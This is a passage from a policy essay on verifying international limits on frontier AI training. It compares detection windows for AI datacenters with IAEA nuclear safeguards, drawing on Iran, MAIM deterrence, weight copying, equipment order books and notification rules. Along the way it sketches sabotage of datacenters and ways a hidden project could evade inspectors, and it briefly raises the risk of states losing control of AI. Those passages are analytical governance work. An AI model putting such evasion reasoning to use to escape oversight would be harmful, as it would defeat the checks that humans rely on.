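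The argument is that rivals have a strong reason to act early, because a state that gets far ahead may be able to dominate them, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of its AI. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training runs, attack power or cooling systems with malware, and finally bomb datacenters. If every major power knows this, none should expect a dash for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

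The paper's argument depends on large datacenters being easy to damage as well as easy to see. Saboteurs could stop one without damaging its chips, for example by cutting the power lines from Southaven to Colossus 2. The paper also recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate and build datacenters away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM would shorten the responding interval in the spare-time formula. A government that has already placed malware in a power plant or assigned missiles to a target doesn't need four years to agree on sanctions, but it still has to know when to attack.

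In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can count chips and datacenters, but that these are poor measures of how close a project is to a breakthrough. A better algorithm may leave no visible trace, and a project spread over many sites is harder to follow. A rival could miss the breakthrough, or mistake ordinary progress for it and attack without good reason. More spying might reduce the uncertainty, but it would also raise tensions and encourage companies to tighten their security.

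In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics by arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information. They argue that large AI projects involve so many people and so much equipment that foreign intelligence services have many ways to learn about them. They also focus on one danger sign, AI systems taking over AI research, rather than on every advance in capability. A state considering handing AI research over to AI systems would have to allow for the chance that its rivals would find out.

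They are right that certainty is unnecessary, but how much certainty a rival needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a government would gain *G* if its project succeeded and lose *C* if a rival sabotaged it. Let *q* be the probability that the rival notices the project, understands it and stops it in time. The project is a bad bet only if:

q > G ÷ (G + C)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a rival needs a better than 50% chance of stopping the project to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the loss, the rival needs a 91% chance. A government that believed AI would bring lasting dominance might consider the gain even larger. Iklé's problem applies here too, because sabotage that only returns a cheat to its starting point leaves it little worse off.

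If observers have a 10% chance of discovering a site in any month, as in the earlier illustration, they would have a 61% chance of finding it during four months of construction and five months of training. That would be enough to deter a cautious government, but not one that valued success ten times as much as it feared sabotage. This calculation assumes that the rival responds as soon as it finds the site. American analysts identified the reactor at Al Kibar in spring 2007, but Israel didn't bomb it until September.

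MAIM is more convincing as a threat against the largest known campuses than against a hidden project. Rivals already know where those campuses are and can prepare for years. Against a hidden project, they would have to prepare and act within the detection window, and they might bomb a site that turns out to be empty, as the tunnels at Kumchang-ri did.

### Attacks on finished datacenters

A government can still inspect a datacenter, cut off its electricity or destroy it after construction is complete. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting.

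The strikes show that a few drones can put large datacenters out of action. But these were general cloud sites, which hold data and run software for many customers, and nobody has shown that Iran was trying to stop an AI project. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and those with copies elsewhere could keep working.

The owner of an AI model could do the same. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The time needed to send them elsewhere is:

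810 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 648 seconds

Copying the model to another site takes about 11 minutes on a fast connection. A model ten times larger would take less than two hours. If the owner sends saved copies to another site during training, an attack before training ends destroys only the work done since the last copy. The project can then resume wherever the owner finds enough chips.

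Inspectors could slow the copying by limiting the site's outgoing connection. At 10 megabits per second, the same file would take seven and a half days to send. The limit would need to be in place before training finished, and it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

Destroying the datacenter would still matter, because the model can't run without chips. One server with eight H100s can run a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B for a small group of users, but running tens of thousands of copies at once, as a project to automate AI research might, would take a large site. An attack after training would therefore limit how widely the owner could use the model. How long that limit lasted would depend more on getting new chips than on finding another building.

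### Material that leaves a nuclear plant

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. On 28 October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since the attacks. This suggests that the bombing stopped production at the known sites for at least 16 months.

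The attacks did not get rid of the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before them, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that is nearly five significant quantities. Much of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have survived, and satellite images have shown vehicles coming and going at the entrance.

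The stockpile of 60% enriched uranium resembles a finished set of AI model weights in that its owner no longer needs the large plant that made it. A small centrifuge hall could enrich the uranium to weapons grade.

Nuclear inspectors have the easier task. Uranium can be in only one place at a time, and moving it takes containers and vehicles. Inspectors also know roughly how much they are looking for. If they recovered all 440.9 kg, or watched Iran dilute it, they could be confident that the declared stock was no longer close to weapons grade. But if a company deleted an AI model in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not tell how many copies were left.

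Even with uranium, an attack can make that accounting much harder. *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reported that the IAEA "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile after the strikes. The agency had also planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day after Iran declared it, but the bombing began that day and the inspectors never went. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (CNA, 2026).

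## Warning signs and notification rules before construction begins

The owner of a large datacenter may have to order equipment months or years ahead, so the detection window can open long before anyone clears land. In the earlier invented example, 20 months of warning made up for a 4-month build. The warning could come from suppliers' order books, or from a rule that makes owners declare a project when they decide to build it.

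### Orders for slow equipment

Gas turbines have one of the longest order queues. Buyers now want more than 100 GW of gas-fired capacity a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Mitsubishi's regional head said the wait was five years or more and that the company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034.

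Other estimates are shorter, and those for Siemens Energy conflict. According to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), a regional sales executive said in April 2026 that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. According to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026), its head of investor relations said in June that it was fully booked until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. EUCI, which runs courses for electric utilities, estimates about three years. The figures may cover different turbine sizes and regions, and some may include reservations as well as firm orders.

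Only part of the delivery wait counts as pre-construction lead, because equipment can arrive after work on the site has started:

pre-construction lead = delivery wait − time from first visible work to delivery

At Colossus 1, generators and the first chips arrived roughly two months after the first roadworks. The table applies the same two-month gap to every input, so it describes a very fast builder who orders everything new. *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, is the source for the transformer and engine waits and the lower figure for turbines. The grid figure comes from Cleanview and covers the slowest American markets.

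| Input | Delivery wait | Who can see the order | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 2–5 years | Manufacturer, later the permit authority | 22–58 months |
| Gas engines | 1–3 years | Manufacturer, later the permit authority | 10–34 months |
| Large transformers | 1–3 years | Manufacturer, often the utility | 10–34 months |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 years or more | Utility and regulator, sometimes the public | Up to 58 months or more |
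| AI chips | A few months to a year, in 2023–24 | Chip designer, chipmaker and server maker | 1–10 months |

The wait for chips varies with demand. Buyers of H100s waited most of a year in 2023 but only a few months by early 2024. The wait can't get much shorter for chips made to order, because turning a blank wafer into a packaged chip takes months.

A few governments could monitor gas turbine orders fairly easily. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy control more than 70% of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The companies are based in Germany, the United States and Japan, so these allied governments could ask them for order books covering most of the world's production.

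An order book shows who bought a turbine but not necessarily what it is for. The buyer could be a utility or a trading company, and a customer who has only reserved a place in the queue may not have chosen a site. A 200 MW site, about the size of the first cluster at Colossus 2, would account for 0.2% of a year's global turbine demand.

A turbine order may give three years' warning, but by itself it doesn't show what the buyer is building or where. A grid application is more informative because it specifies a place and an amount of power. But developers often apply in several places for a single project, and many projects never go ahead. A chip order gives the shortest warning and the clearest evidence of purpose, since few people buy 100,000 AI chips for anything but an AI datacenter. An analyst who can match a chip order to a grid application knows roughly what the buyer is building and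 where.

### Equipment already in stock

This warning disappears if the owner already has the equipment or can get it from someone who has bought or ordered it. For Colossus 1, xAI rented generators and took over chips that Nvidia had been due to deliver to Tesla. Nvidia's original order records would have led an investigator to Tesla instead of xAI.

Long queues encourage buyers to build up stocks. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that developers facing years-long waits for grid connections are placing bulk orders for trailer-mounted turbines built around old airliner engine cores. Customers increasingly pay deposits to reserve future production slots. Siemens Energy says datacenter customers will also pay extra for faster delivery.

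Suppose a company orders turbines in 2026 for sites it hasn't chosen, receives them in 2029 and then sends some to a secret site. Even though the order was placed three years earlier, it would give outsiders no warning about that site. They would know only that the company had a lot of turbines. To find the site, they would have to track the turbines after delivery, including any that were resold.

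Stocks of chips matter even more, because chips are small enough to store and move easily. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so a treaty can't ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their point about absolute numbers is correct for any fixed threshold, because a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s can complete the same training run however many chips everyone else has bought since.

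### The chip factory and the enrichment plant

Arguably, an enrichment plant should be compared with a chip factory rather than a datacenter, because the plant makes the scarce ingredient of a bomb, while a datacenter only uses chips that a factory has already made. On that comparison, most of the difference in construction speed disappears. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico took just under four years. TSMC announced its project in May 2020, which gave the public almost a year's notice before construction began.

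An advanced chip factory is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. They think this supply chain would be fairly easy for outsiders to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they note that China is developing its own. By contrast, Kemp argued that nearly any country could build basic centrifuges and house them in an ordinary building.

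The comparison is weaker for the two plants' products. Reactor-grade uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors another chance to detect cheating. A chip leaves the factory ready for either permitted or forbidden work. Monitoring the factory can establish how many chips exist and who first received them, but not how they are later used.

A working factory can also produce enough chips for a cluster in days. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer. If four in five work, 100,000 chips need about 2,100 wafers, or roughly three days' output from a factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month. Construction therefore gives a long warning only once, before the factory opens. But watchers benefit because chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while uranium-235 keeps almost indefinitely, so a hidden stock of chips has to be replaced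 from a factory.

The length of the detection window depends on what a country has when it starts. Suppose the feared result is the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, which takes 100,000 H100s about five months, and the datacenter takes four months to build. A country with no chips can build the datacenter while it builds a chip factory or waits for a seller to deliver chips.

| Starting position | First sign | Detection window |
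|---|---|---|
| No chips and nobody willing to sell them | Chip factory under construction | About 4 years |
| A willing seller with a nine-month wait | Chip order | About 14 months |
| Chips in storage | Work on the datacenter | About 9 months |
| A finished datacenter with chips | Start of training | About 5 months |

The chip factory is the right comparison for a country that can't get chips any other way. The datacenter is the better comparison for the United States and China, which already have large stocks of chips.

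Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Their draft agreement instead keeps both, so that people can go on using AI, and relies on monitoring. It is stricter about factories than about chips because a factory keeps producing for years. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of a council led by the United States and China. The council could also limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

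MIRI argues in a follow-up that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could detect and deter projects in countries outside the agreement. This is plausible for a country in the first row of the table, but much less so for one that already has enough chips in storage.

### From 180 days' notice to the decision to build

Nuclear inspectors already have a rule for when an owner must declare a new facility. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annex to a country's agreement with the IAEA, originally required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility, according to a legal statement by the IAEA (2009).

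Six months' notice was reasonable for an agency whose job was to keep track of declared material. Its inspectors needed time to decide where to put cameras and seals, and an empty building contained no material to measure. But the rule gave almost no warning of construction. Urenco's plant took 46 months from the start of construction to first enrichment, so an owner on the same schedule could have waited 40 months before notifying the agency.

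The weakness in the notification rules became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq that included an unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat. Iraq could argue that it didn't have to declare the plant yet because no nuclear material had reached it. According to an IAEA report to its General Conference, the agency's board reaffirmed from 1992 onward that safeguards had to establish that a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. Checking completeness meant looking for whole facilities that a country had left out.

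The modified Code 3.1, also from 1992, requires states to submit preliminary design information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorise construction has been taken", and more detailed designs as the project advances. An undeclared construction site is therefore a breach from its first day, whatever the owner intends to do there. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* wanted to reserve enrichment and plutonium production for an international authority for much the same reason, since anyone else doing that work would then be in breach whatever their purpose.

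The modified rule applied only to countries that accepted it, and Iran accepted it on 26 February 2003, six months after Natanz was exposed. Iran first tested a centrifuge there with uranium gas in June 2003, so under the old rule its declaration would have been due around the end of 2002. This is a large part of why revealing a half-built enrichment plant in August 2002 didn't prove a breach.

A notice rule can also cover a change of use. Under draft regulations from the UK government (2026), an operator that decides to change a nuclear facility's purpose must send preliminary design information as soon as it makes that decision, and information based on the final design at least 200 days before the change starts. A similar rule for datacenters would cover a switch from permitted to forbidden training, which involves no construction. It would be much harder to enforce, because converting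 a nuclear plant usually means altering pipes and equipment, while a datacenter's owner only has to start a different program.

### Iran's suspension and Fordow

On 29 March 2007 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day version of the notification rule. The next day the agency asked Iran to reconsider, but in May 2008 it reported no progress (IAEA, 2008). The agency held that under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement neither side could change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement contained no mechanism for suspending them.

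The dispute took on practical importance on 21 September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about the enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, a few months after its letter. World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration* reports that the IAEA questioned that date because satellite images showed earlier work at the site.

If Iran decided before March 2007 to build, it broke a rule it accepted at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that a later decision would also have been a breach, because Iran's suspension of the rule had no legal effect. In a report quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, the IAEA agreed that Iran gave notice too late, even by Iran's own account of the dates.

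| Rule | When notice of Fordow was due | Iran's notice in September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Code 3.1 | About June 2011, 180 days before enrichment began | About 21 months early |
| Modified Code 3.1, on Iran's dates | Second half of 2007 | About 21–27 months late |
| Modified Code 3.1, if Iran decided in 2006 | 2006 | About 33–45 months late |

Even if Iran's dates are right, the choice of notification rule changed how much warning was due by three and a half to four years. Few other measures could add that much. The rule probably didn't prompt Iran to declare the plant, though, because Western governments were already watching it and were about to reveal it.

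Inspectors worked quickly after the notice. Iran agreed on 4 October to give them access, sent preliminary design information on 18 October and let them in on 26 and 27 October, according to the IAEA (2009). They found an enrichment plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for up to 3,000 centrifuges and no nuclear material inside. The board rebuked Iran on 27 November, 67 days after the notice. It had taken 37 months to find Iran in non-compliance after the exposure of Natanz.

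The comparison makes the notice rule look more effective than it was, because by 2009 the IAEA's board had been arguing with Iran for years, and its rebuke stopped short of another formal finding of non-compliance. But the inspectors could criticise the late notice without proving what Iran meant to do with the plant. The late notice also made them less confident that Iran had no other secret facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

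The rule did not speed up the response. In June 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (IAEA, 2011), and Fordow began enriching uranium 18 months later.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would regulate chips and training runs together. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it, hand over the code, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing.

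The agreement would also require governments to declare every group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find the chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, and production would stop at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

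The choice of 16 chips comes from the training formula. At the chips' faster 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. An owner intending to cheat could finish a run on such a cluster before anyone read a report about it, so the agreement has to control the cluster itself.

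The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest groups of chips. An appendix to the same paper gives an expected timeline in which authorities register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but reach groups of 16 only in the second year. The paper describes its numbers as guesses that need further study and suggests a staged schedule as an alternative.

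Unlike modified Code 3.1, the draft's rules on chips don't set a deadline based on the decision to build. At Colossus 1, the first rack arrived around 3 July 2024, so 14 days' notice would have been due around 19 June. By then, work on the site had been visible for eight weeks and the company had announced the project. The approval requirement is therefore more useful than the notice, because inspectors could delay the chips for as long as they needed.

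The old IAEA rule would have worked surprisingly well in Memphis. Counting 180 days back from the first training run on 22 July gives a deadline of 24 January, three months before the first roadworks. xAI would have had to declare the project before its earliest known talks with city officials, or else postpone training. A deadline counted back from first operation requires six months' notice however fast the project is, though that is little warning of a slow one. A rule based on the decision to build is weaker for fast projects, because the builder can claim to have decided only a week before starting construction. An AI agreement could require notice on whichever of the two dates comes first.

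### Design checks and supplier records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND and other institutions, sets a much higher threshold, focusing on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for, and inspectors would look for false or missing declarations. The paper describes six "layers" of checks, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. Any one layer could in principle be sufficient on its own.

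Baker and colleagues class checks before and during construction as supplements to the six, because a determined cheat could get around them or because they cover only part of the problem. One such check is design information verification, an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a building with its declared plans and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms or pipes. In a datacenter, they would look for a room that could hold an undeclared cluster. The practice works only at a site the owner has declared.

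Supplier records can help inspectors find undeclared sites. A datacenter needs many specialised parts besides chips, and suppliers could disclose their sales to inspectors in confidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds a datacenter underwater to hide it from satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose staff could then reveal the project. Records could also help inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, though Baker and colleagues expect this to be difficult for chips already sold.

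The ranking makes sense if the aim is proof, because a front company can buy transformers and a supplier can falsify its records. But the paper also says many of the technical checks in its stronger layers don't exist yet or still need serious testing. Governments could start asking turbine and transformer makers for sales records much sooner. A lead that points to the right province a year early is useful even if it isn't proof.

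### Laws on notice

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their usual 16-bit speed, so the first Colossus cluster would have been about at this threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered companies' plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

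The best-known AI laws now in force regulate models. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP. That notice can come before training ends, but the cluster may have been running for months. California's 2025 law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information. EU energy-efficiency rules do cover datacenters, but they require owners to report each year on past performance. None of these laws requires an owner to declare a new facility specifically as an AI cluster before switching it on.

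Export controls come closer to a notification rule, at least for the US government. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A seller that needs a licence has to tell American officials about the buyer before shipping the chips, which can give warning of a foreign cluster. The controls give no warning about clusters inside the United States or about smuggled chips.

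In many places, ordinary permit applications also alert local officials to a datacenter before it operates. But these officials are concerned with noise, water or air pollution and have no particular reason to ask how many chips the building will hold. Operation can also begin before permits are granted, as in Memphis, where xAI was running gas generators long before it had permits for them.

### Secrecy, targeting and states that don't declare

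Datacenter developers often buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, because an early announcement raises prices and alerts competitors. Requiring developers to give notice when they decide to build would reveal these plans at their most sensitive stage, but an inspectorate could keep the declarations confidential, as the IAEA does with reactor designs. Baker and colleagues also consider who owns a cluster much less sensitive than how it is used, because declaring its use would involve a company's models and code.

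A low threshold burdens small owners. Under the MIRI draft, a university laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers would be exempt, but adding a third would bring it into the monitoring system. The laboratory might have to move its machines to another building and use them remotely. A threshold of several thousand chips would spare nearly all such owners, but a violator could split a large project among many sites that each fall below the threshold.

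Early notice can also give an attacker a list of targets. A journalist in Common Dreams (2009) read Iran's 2007 suspension as a hedge against American air strikes. Under that reading, Iran could build a backup plant in secret and still promise to declare it six months before introducing nuclear material. Iran may instead have wanted the secrecy for a weapons option. But the fear of attack was not far-fetched, given that American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025.

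Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use declarations to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Both could have retaliated after an attack, so the exchange was much safer for them than it would be for a weaker country. The precedent supports declarations between the United States and China more than it supports a worldwide rule.

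Notification rules won't make a government declare a site it intends to hide. Syria never declared Al Kibar, and a secret AI project would presumably go undeclared too. The rules would still make it easier to act on other evidence. If turbine makers reported delivering 200 MW of equipment and no declared site accounted for it, inspectors could demand an explanation before they knew what the turbines were for.
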